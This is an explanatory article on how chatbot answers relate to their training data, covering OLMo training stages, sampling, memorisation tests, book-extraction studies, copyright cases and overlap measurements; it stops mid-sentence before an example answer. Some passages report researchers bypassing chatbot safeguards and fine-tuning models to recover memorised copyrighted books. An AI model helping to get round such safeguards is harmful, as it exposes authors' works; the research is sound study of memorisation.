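# How chatbot responses relate to the human-written data and contractor feedback used in training

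## How a chatbot is trained and where human writing enters

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a computer program that takes in text and replies with text. It is built on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run examples through it and, after each batch, adjust the weights slightly to improve its performance on those examples. Almost all of the examples come directly or indirectly from people. Most are pages that people published for their own reasons. Some are sample answers written by paid contractors, or contractors' judgments about which of two answers is better. A growing share is the output of other models, which themselves learned from human text.

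People disagree about how a chatbot's answers relate to the human writing and feedback used to train it. One popular account is that the chatbot stitches together pieces of existing text. Another is that asking a chatbot a question is much like asking the average contractor who wrote its sample answers. The stitching account is based on the first stage of training and the contractor account on a later, far smaller stage, so this section describes the stages in order. Its running example is the question "top ten sights in Amsterdam", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has used to argue for the contractor account.

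The companies behind the best-known chatbots mostly keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family of models that the institute released with the full training text, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which was released the same way. The sizes for OLMo 2 below come from *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

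| Stage | Training material | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Published text | 22.4 TB | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text and model-written exercises | 5.14 TB | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | 939,000 | 2,152,112 |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 378,000 | 259,922 |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems with a way to score answers | 29,900 | 171,950 |

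Instruct is the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3. Its developers started it from the weights of a sibling model that had already trained on about 2.25 million answers with written-out reasoning. Counting those answers, Instruct's training included about twice as many example answers as the table shows. It is unknown whether commercial chatbots have similar proportions.

### Predicting published text

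Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a forecast of which one comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developers run a huge body of text through the model and compare each forecast with the token that in fact came next. The measure of error, or loss, is

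$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.61. Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers $L$.

This loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match how often writers choose each continuation. Suppose that after some opening phrase 70% of writers continue one way and 30% another. A model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives 0.99 to the more common one and 0.01 to the other has an average loss of 1.39. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to estimate how often each kind of writer appears and which kind the text so far suggests, rather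 than to imitate a blended, average writer.

Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34,000 years to read Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens of text. Web pages make up 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

The people who wrote this text were not writing for a chatbot, and they had no say in what the developers kept. Ettinger and colleagues cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by removing spam, non-English text, and duplicates. They then scored the remaining pages with a small classifier and repeated the best-scoring ones up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good text included answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The web text used to train Olmo 3 therefore already leans towards pages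 that resemble a helpful explanation.

A shorter stage called midtraining follows, using the same loss on more carefully selected text. Models wrote or rewrote about 58% of Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens, according to the labels in Ettinger and colleagues' inventory. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. In such cases, the model may supply the wording for a fact that came from a person.

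The result is a base model, which continues text as a document might. Given only the words "top ten sights in Amsterdam", it could produce a list, the next entry in a travel site's menu ("top ten sights in Antwerp"), or a forum post complaining that all such lists leave out the free ferries. These examples are invented, but a model trained to predict the next token could produce any of them, because the web contains documents of each kind. An Olmo 3 base model would probably produce a list more often than an older base model, because its midtraining text includes about 6 billion tokens of instructions with answers.

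### Example answers

All training after this point is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a chatbot. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an example answer (a demonstration), and train the model to predict the answer token by token. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Barbero and colleagues point out that these markers typically appear only in post-training, so they reliably signal that an assistant's answer should follow.

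In the classic form of this stage, contractors write the demonstrations. For the Amsterdam question, a contractor might spend twenty minutes on a search engine and type up a list with a sentence on each sight. The Olmo 3 recipe uses little contractor writing. Models wrote most of the answers, though many of the prompts came from people, including 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. A "typical contractor" contributes to these demonstrations mainly indirectly, through earlier work that helped train the models that wrote them.

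Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. In *OLMOTRACE*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 4,611 billion training tokens for the largest OLMo 2 chatbot. All kinds of post-training together account for 1.6 billion of these, or about one token in 2,900.

Training on demonstrations mainly makes the model answer the Amsterdam question, using a short opening line and ten numbered items with a sentence on each. This doesn't require a demonstration about Amsterdam, because demonstrations about Lisbon or slow-cooker recipes also make numbered lists more likely after requests for a top ten. If no demonstration contained the names of the sights, they have to come from the earlier stages of training.

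### Choices between answers

The model learns to imitate demonstrations. Preference ratings indicate which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Traditionally, contractors make these judgements, and the developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score any number of new answers that no person has read, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

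OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot itself so that the better answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

The effect of a comparison depends on which model wrote the two answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier post-training recipe, lists 19,444 "on-policy" comparisons built on its fine-tuning prompts and 96,911 "off-policy" ones. On-policy answers come from the model being trained, so the judgement is a choice among things the model already produces. Off-policy answers come from other models, and training on them can also move the model towards wording it would seldom have produced on its own.

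Olmo 3's preference pairs involve hardly any human judgement. For many of them, the developers took an answer from a large Qwen model as the better one and an answer from a very small Qwen model as the worse one, without anyone checking. GPT-4.1 judged the rest. An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows that training on such pairs can improve a model even when imitating the better answers makes it worse. They started with a development version of their reasoning model that had an average benchmark score of 70.3. Further fine-tuning on the better answers alone lowered the score to 64.5, while training on the same answers paired with the worse ones raised it to 72.9. The better answers were apparently no longer good enough to be worth copying, but the model could still learn from how they differed from the worse ones. The experiment covered mathematics, code and reasoning, so the result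 may not hold for travel advice.

In the Amsterdam example, this stage determines details such as how long the entries are and whether the list includes a paragraph on tram tickets. Model judges tend to rate longer answers higher, and large models also write longer ones, so training on these judgments makes a chatbot wordy. Ettinger and colleagues therefore dropped chat pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This filter probably affects the length of Olmo 3's Amsterdam list more than any travel writer's work does.

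### Scores for the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3's developers have the model write several answers to each prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score, so that training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

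The score may come from a reward model. For some problems a mechanical check is enough, and the score is then called a verifiable reward. In Olmo 3, a mathematics answer scores 1 if its final result equals the reference result and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass a set of software tests. If the prompt contains checkable instructions, such as a word limit, small programs check whether the answer follows them. At this stage people mostly contribute problems and answer keys. For instance, 12,234 of the prompts come from a set of college-level examination questions with answers by subject experts. Nobody shows the model how to get from the problem to the result, and the reward favours any method that leads to correct results, whether or not a person ever wrote it down.

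A program could check that the list of Amsterdam sights has exactly ten entries, but there is no answer key for the sights themselves. Olmo 3's training recipe has a Qwen model read the answer and score its quality from 0 to 1.

### How an answer comes about

When a user sends a question, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, as it did in pretraining. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

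If each sight in the Amsterdam list is treated as one token for simplicity, the model might give the Rijksmuseum a probability of 0.6 after "1.", the Anne Frank House 0.3 and the Van Gogh Museum 0.1. Two settings usually sharpen these probabilities before the model picks a token. Temperature raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T = 0.6$, which Ettinger and colleagues use for most of their tests, the three become 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. Their other setting, a top-p of 0.95, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 95%. This removes the Van Gogh Museum, so the list opens with the Rijksmuseum about three times in four and with the Anne Frank House otherwise. The chosen sight then becomes part of the text and shifts the probabilities for everything after it.

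The program never searches a store of finished answers, and it is too small to hold all of its training text. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 GB at two bytes each. Its pretraining text takes up 22.4 TB, about 350 times as much, and no lossless method compresses ordinary prose nearly that much. The weights still have plenty of room for particular passages, and models do store some of those word for word.

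Many chatbots can also search the web. The software fetches pages and adds them to the prompt, where they affect the probabilities just as the user's question does, without changing the weights. Olmo 3's developers trained it to search using, among other things, 6,600 sessions in which a GPT-5 system looked things up through Google. If a chatbot with a search tool returns a sentence from a tourist board's website, it may have copied the sentence from its prompt, so the match is not evidence that its weights contain the sentence. Dates sometimes show which source the chatbot used. Olmo 3's web text ends in December 2024, so news that a museum opened in 2026 can reach its answer only through the prompt.

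OLMoTrace, a tool by Liu and colleagues, searches the training data for word-for-word matches with parts of a finished answer. It has no effect on the answer, whereas a search system fetches documents beforehand to influence what the model writes.

### What an answer can owe to its training material

The simplest relation is copying, where the model has stored a passage and reproduces it. The entry on the Anne Frank House, for example, would be a word-for-word copy of a sentence from a guidebook's website. A matching string does not prove copying, because a phrase like "one of the most visited museums in" is common enough to arise without any particular source. Liu and colleagues warn against reading their matches as causes of the output.

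In recombination, each phrase or fact in a response appears somewhere in the training text, but the arrangement does not. For example, a chatbot's list of ten sights in Amsterdam could easily draw on hundreds of pages and put the sights in an order that appears on none of them.

A model may also imitate a kind of author, such as a travel blogger or a conscientious contractor with twenty minutes to write, by producing what that person would have written without copying any of their sentences. According to the contractor account, chatbots imitate contractors in this sense.

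Raters, whether people or other models, influence a chatbot's answers by choosing among responses it has already written, so they add no wording of their own. For example, if the model writes both chatty and terse lists and a rater prefers the terse ones, training makes terse lists more frequent.

Generalisation means handling a case that the training text does not cover. For example, a user might ask for ten sights in Amsterdam, in an order that suits someone with a pushchair, four hours and a dislike of queues. Quite possibly no web page answers this request. A good reply needs facts about Amsterdam and a learned way of planning a route. The line between recombination and generalisation is partly a matter of definition, because the facts and the planning method may each have appeared in training, though never for a visitor with these needs.

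## Text a model has memorised word for word

If a chatbot reproduces a guidebook's sentence about the Anne Frank House without looking it up, its weights must hold that sentence in some form. Researchers say a model has memorised a particular training text when its weights contain enough information to reproduce it. Getting the text out, usually with a prompt, is called extraction. Extracting a long enough passage is good evidence that the model memorised it. A failed attempt is poor evidence that it didn't, because researchers may not have found the right prompt, or the chatbot's later training may make it refuse to produce the passage.

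A chatbot can output a training text without having memorised it. If a user types the first line of a Harry Potter novel and tells the chatbot to repeat it, it will, just as it would repeat a line the user had made up. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this on the chat version of the largest OLMo 2 model, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both kinds equally often.

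That example is deliberately silly, but serious methods have the same problem. One method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence but is shorter than the sentence itself, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. It succeeds with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take. Cooper and colleagues found that it worked just as well on Meta's Llama 2 with a remark a basketball player made in the 2026 NBA finals, long after the model's training data ends. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did. Cooper and colleagues argue that every claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen.

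### The prefix test

The standard test for memorisation gives the model the beginning of a training passage, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the rest, called the suffix. Each is usually 50 tokens long. In the basic version, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the output never varies and each passage counts as either memorised or not.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found that this version misses some memorised passages. In one example, they gave a prefix to Pythia 12B, an open research model. The correct token was the most probable one for each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but only the second most probable for the 37th. The software picked the wrong token there, and the output never returned to the passage. Had it picked the correct one, the correct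 token would have been the most probable at every remaining step. Most chatbots draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and under one common way of doing so this model produces the entire suffix 16.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues therefore replace pass or fail with a probability. For a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, it is

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

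where $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$ of the passage. Nobody has to generate any text to compute this. A single run of the passage through the model gives the probability of every token in it. The number of attempts $n$ that produces the suffix at least once with probability $q$ is then

$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.162$, the suffix appears after about six attempts on average, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched it.

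Exact matching is also too strict for some purposes. A near-perfect copy of a British novel fails an exact-match test if the model writes "Mom" instead of "Mum". Tests of near-verbatim recall allow small differences, such as up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in a 50-token suffix.

All these tests require the tester to already have the training text. In its 2024 discussion of extractable memorisation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* therefore treats their results as a loose upper bound on what an outsider could recover. The loose lower bound comes from attacks in which researchers have only the model's output and search the public internet for matches. Neither is an upper bound on what the weights hold, because a prefix test can also miss memorised text.

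### Why the usual minimum is 50 tokens

Short matches can happen by chance. If a model correctly predicts the next token of an unfamiliar text half the time, it will match five tokens in a row with a probability of $0.5^5$, or about 3%, and 50 tokens with a probability of $0.5^{50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. Researchers therefore usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words.

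Real text varies much more in predictability than this calculation assumes. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the largest OLMo 2 base model and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ends. With ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The rate for the new passages, with a small statistical allowance, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extraction matched what the model achieves on text it wasn't trained on. The coin-flip calculation predicts a chance rate of only 0.1%. Presumably some endings, such as the rest of a long official name, are nearly certain for any model trained on a lot of English.

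With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% figure is probably too high, because it comes from a single match in a passage that turned out to have a near-copy in the training data. The longer test finds fewer passages, but almost all of them are memorised.

Some researchers doubt that even long matches are evidence of memorisation, because models can complete passages that did not occur word for word in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that this work doesn't account for near-copies that stayed in the data. Websites repeat each other with small changes, so deleting every exact copy of a passage can leave slightly different versions behind. This objection to those experiments seems right. It also means that a long match shows that the wording was somewhere in the training data, but not which document it came from.

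### From snippets to whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted word-for-word training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The following year they found that models reproduce more of their training text if they have more weights, if the text occurs more often in the data, and if the prompt contains more of it. The usual test, which prompts a model with the start of a training passage, rarely works on a chatbot because it answers the prompt instead of continuing it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found ways around this and recovered training text from ChatGPT.

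These studies mostly reported averages over many random passages. An average can be tiny even if a model has memorised a few works from beginning to end. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorisation one book at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights, all of which were text-continuation models, not chatbots. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models.

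They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. To meet this demanding standard, a model must give the 50 correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87%. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. The table shows how coverage falls when the required probability rises from 1% to 50%.

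| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
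| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Passages that meet the 0.1% threshold for Llama 3.1 70B cover about 96.3% of the Harry Potter book. The results for most of the 200 books are closer to those for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 meet the threshold for the same model.

The method also works on books that the models could not have memorised. Cooper and colleagues ran it on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ends. Only copyright notices and popular quotations counted as extracted. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, one of the four, even the most probable suffix was about ten trillion times too improbable to count.

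High coverage doesn't by itself mean that a model can reproduce a whole book, since every window starts with 50 tokens of the real text. The researchers therefore tried to extract the whole Harry Potter book in a single run. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D", always kept the most probable continuations, and fed the model's output back into it. They had to add the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. They describe this as an extreme case.

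Popularity probably explains much of the difference between books, because people quote popular books all over the web and each quotation adds another copy to the training data. The seven largest models all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations. But models of similar size also differ on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* is 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model. Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't said whether they trained on Books3, so the difference could come from either the data or the training method.

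The amount of memorised text that a test finds also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* is about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, so testing with only the shorter prompts would miss most of what the model had memorised.

In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed 0.1% threshold with one measured for each book. They paired each book with a newer one by the same author and removed any quotations from older texts, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that recur in the book paired with *The Hunger Games*. The threshold was the highest probability the model gave to any of the newer book's remaining text. For Llama 3.1 70B the thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, and by this standard the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

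The researchers acknowledge that a threshold based on one other book has no known error rate. Still, 55.6% of the novel remains above a threshold 100,000 times higher, so the result doesn't depend on the threshold's exact value.

A user who samples from 50-token prompts would see very little of this text. Even with 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of the novel is likely to come out word for word, or 18.7% with small errors allowed. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. For such passages, memorisation means that the model assigns the author's wording a far higher probability than comparable new prose. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if somebody could realistically extract it.

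Commercial chatbots have memorised whole books too. An experiment published in 2026 measured how much of the same Harry Potter book four of them would reproduce in long, nearly exact blocks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, xAI's Grok 3 70.3% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 4.0%. The researchers bypassed safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but didn't have to for the other two. They also used different settings for each model, so the figures aren't a ranking. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and its low score may reflect that refusal more than how much of the book it had memorised. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

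### The dispute over fine-tuned chatbots

If later training makes a chatbot withhold memorised text, further training might undo this. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Xinyue Liu and colleagues (2026) claim that it does, on a large scale. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to write out a passage in a given author's style from a summary of its plot. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. By their measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

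The choice of novels for fine-tuning hardly mattered. Models fine-tuned only on books by Haruki Murakami reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. The fine-tuning data didn't contain that text, so the models must have memorised it earlier. The longest unbroken match was more than 460 words long.

A. Feder Cooper, the first author of both the Wikipedia and the book experiments, disputes Liu and colleagues' headline figure because of the way they add up their matches. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts that the long matches are genuine and finds it plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of memorised text.

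The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and generated 100 outputs for each, roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains. If any output included a run of five words that occurred in the book, the measure marked every place it occurred as covered. Five words are far fewer than the usual 37, and 100 outputs per excerpt create many opportunities for matches to occur by chance.

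The prompts may make this worse. Each summary was about half as long as the excerpt and described its events in the original order, with the characters' names. Liu and colleagues discounted any five-word run that also occurred in the summary, but a model can still produce a match by combining words from different parts of the summary. In an example that Cooper made up, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a late-night decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which also appears in the book, and all eight words count as memorised.

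In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave a coverage of 20–51% even though no output contained more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was supposed to expand.

Liu and colleagues did not run the obvious check, which is to repeat the whole procedure with books published after the models' training. They did fine-tune the models on synthetic stories instead of real novels, and described the resulting extraction as near zero. But Cooper points out that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that experiment. Chance can hardly explain all such scores, though, because Gemini and DeepSeek, which scored 28.2% and 20.3% on the same book, also produced exact runs of 64 and 90 words.

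A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contains two checks that bear on Cooper's objections, although it doesn't cite the critique. In the first, Liu and colleagues compared books with outputs the models had written for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% when they fine-tuned and tested on the same author and 48.5% when they fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors. Five-word coincidences are therefore common, but they can't explain most of the average score. The 11.1% figure probably underestimates the error, though, because a summary of an unrelated book doesn't supply the right names and events.

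In the second check, the similarity between summary and excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model (between −0.04 and 0.08 for all four measures of similarity). This supports the view that the long matches don't come from the prompt, which Cooper never disputed, but it doesn't settle how many of the short ones do.

They also found that 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarised. This is harder to explain by leakage, because a summary of one scene can't easily supply 20 words in a row from another.

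On balance, fine-tuning makes these chatbots produce long stretches of books that they otherwise would not. The 85–90% figure is not a reliable measure of how much, and nobody has run the comparison with new books that could correct it. A user also could not read 85–90% of a novel this way, because the matching fragments are mixed with invented text and can't be found without the book. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

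The same paper has results for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both as a base model and as a chatbot. The base model's coverage was 92.0%, and it produced runs of up to 2,680 words. The chatbot's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning the chatbot raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The percentages have the problems described above, but a 2,680-word run is clear evidence of memorisation. Post-training seems to have made the model much less likely to recite memorised text, while leaving much of that text in the weights.

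### How much a model can hold

John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights can store 252 billion bits, or about 32 GB. If it was trained on some 15 trillion tokens, it has one bit of storage for about every 60 tokens.

Storing a passage takes fewer bits if the model could have guessed most of it without memorising it. If the model would have given each correct token a probability of one half, each token takes one bit to store. At that rate, the model could store at most 1.7% of its training text, and only by using its entire capacity.

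By the same arithmetic, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which has a little over 100,000 tokens, would take up about 13 kilobytes. Even if real prose takes up several times as much space, a thousand such novels would use well under 1% of the model's capacity. A model can therefore hold many complete books and still have memorised almost none of its training data.

These figures are extrapolated from Morris and colleagues' measurements of models with far fewer than 70 billion weights, and the storage per weight may change with model size or training method. The conclusion that a model can't have memorised most of its training text is safer than the exact percentage, because the weights take up far less space than the text.

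### Memorised text in court

Courts have disagreed on whether a model that has memorised a work legally contains a copy of it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, and held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London rejected a similar argument about the image generator Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, because it found that the model did not store its training images. Liu and colleagues suggest that proof of stored copies might have changed that outcome. US judges held in 2025 that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, partly because there was no evidence that the models' answers reproduced the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues point out that authors who do have such evidence may still find it hard to sue as a group, because a model may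 have memorised all of one plaintiff's book and almost none of another's.

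## How much of an everyday answer already exists elsewhere

Most people ask a chatbot for things like a travel tip or an explanation of inflation. Few try to extract its training text, for example by typing in the first 50 tokens of a novel. A chatbot that has memorised whole books could still answer everyday questions in almost entirely new wording.

### Ordinary requests to the chatbots of 2024

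In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much existing text chatbots reproduce without being asked to. They gave 11 chatbots 3,696 ordinary prompts for 15 kinds of writing, including travel blog posts, tutorials, encyclopedia articles, film reviews and recommendation letters. More than half the prompts came from two Reddit forums, one for story ideas and one for simple explanations. The chatbots were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5, all of which now have successors.

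The training data of these chatbots is private, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of public web text from March 2022 or earlier instead. They looked for strings of at least 50 characters, or about nine words, that occurred there exactly. The overlap rate of an answer is the share of its characters that belong to such a string:

$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\ell_i \geq 50]$$

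Here $n$ is the number of characters in the answer and $\ell_i$ is the length of the longest matching string that contains character $i$. The bracket equals 1 if that length is at least 50 and 0 otherwise. If the prompt contained part of a match, the researchers subtracted the length of that part, because the chatbot might have copied it from the user.

Average overlap rates ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. At 10%, a 300-word answer contains about 30 matching words, in three or four short strings. Nearly 73,000 answers from real conversations with older chatbots had similar rates.

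Aerni and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, since the chatbots also trained on newer and private text. That isn't guaranteed, because developers filter the web heavily before training, and a particular model may not have been trained on some pages in the snapshot.

Explanatory text overlapped three to ten times as much as creative text. This is roughly what one would expect, because there are fewer ways to define a black hole than to begin a story about one. Encyclopedia articles had the highest average overlap, at over 27%, while half of the stories written for the Reddit forum contained no match.

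The researchers asked each model for news articles about real events from before and after its training data ended, to separate memorisation from shared phrasing. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. A model can't have memorised reports of the later events, so their overlap rate shows how much overlap comes from the general language of news. By this comparison, that language accounts for a little over half of the overlap in articles about the earlier events, and memorised text for much of the rest.

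Long matches were rare. Almost every answer contained a match of 30 characters, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters and about 0.01% one of 1,000. Most of the overlap therefore consists of strings not much longer than the minimum. The longest match was 1,170 characters of Wikipedia's article on black holes, which Claude 3 Opus produced when asked for an encyclopedia article on them. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of a configuration file in a tutorial on the web server Nginx. Only a few answers fit the popular account of a chatbot stitching together existing text. They joined several long passages from different websites, which gave them overlap rates close to 100%.

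Telling the chatbots to avoid any wording found online cut the average overlap from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Even with this instruction, the chatbots occasionally produced matches of 600 to 700 characters.

### Comparison with human writers

People also reuse phrases, often without knowing it. Aerni and colleagues therefore applied the same measure to 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit and to 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. People had posted all of these after the cutoff date for the chatbots' training data, and none appeared in the web snapshot.

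The median overlap rate for human writers was zero in all three groups, so at least half of the human texts in each group contained no match of 50 characters. The median for chatbots was as high as 7.5%. Only OpenAI's models matched the human median of zero, and only on stories.

The film reviews were an exception. Their median overlap rate was zero, but their average was over 7% because a small number of reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap rate of at least 80%, the researchers found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other websites.

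Style may explain part of the remaining gap. Chatbots write polished, conventional prose, which resembles published text more than a Reddit comment does. A professional travel writer might also score above zero. Encyclopedia articles, where the chatbots overlapped most, had no human comparison.

Human text that is really new is hard to find, which is partly why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-2 and three smaller models by counting n-grams, or runs of n words. An n-gram is novel if it doesn't occur in the training data or earlier in the same text. For comparison, they used human text that the models' developers had held back from the same collection for testing.

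In text from the smaller models, which had trained on Wikipedia, 2–3% of word pairs were novel, compared with 6% in the human text. Among runs of more than six words, all the models had a higher share of novel runs than the human text did. Even so, GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of over 1,000 words. The Wikipedia models all produced the same 100-word passage about the Boat Race, a British rowing competition. That passage occurs 56 times in Wikipedia's articles on individual races.

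Repetition of this kind also makes the human text in the comparison look less original than it is. If a collection contains several copies of a page and the developers choose test documents at random, some copies end up in the training data and others in the test set. The human text in the test set then appears to be copied from the training data, although its author copied nothing. A model that writes mostly new sentences will look more original than the human text in such a test set.

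Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, examined the Pile, the collection of 334 billion tokens on which the Pythia models trained. They sampled documents from its test set and cut each to its first 1,000 tokens. A quarter of these shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% appeared there in full. Because of this overlap, they compared Pythia's output with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete.

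| Length of run | Novel in Pythia 12B's text | Novel in new human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

With this fairer comparison, the model was less original than people for text sequences of every length above four tokens. The older test set would have given the opposite result.

Model size may also contribute to the difference from the 2021 study, because larger Pythia models reused longer runs than smaller ones. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 also reduced the share of novel ten-token runs from 93% to 71%. But Aerni and colleagues found almost no difference between temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in chatbots, perhaps because post-training has concentrated a chatbot's probabilities on a few tokens.

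### One answer at two thresholds

Suppose a user asks what to expect at the Anne Frank House and receives this answer:

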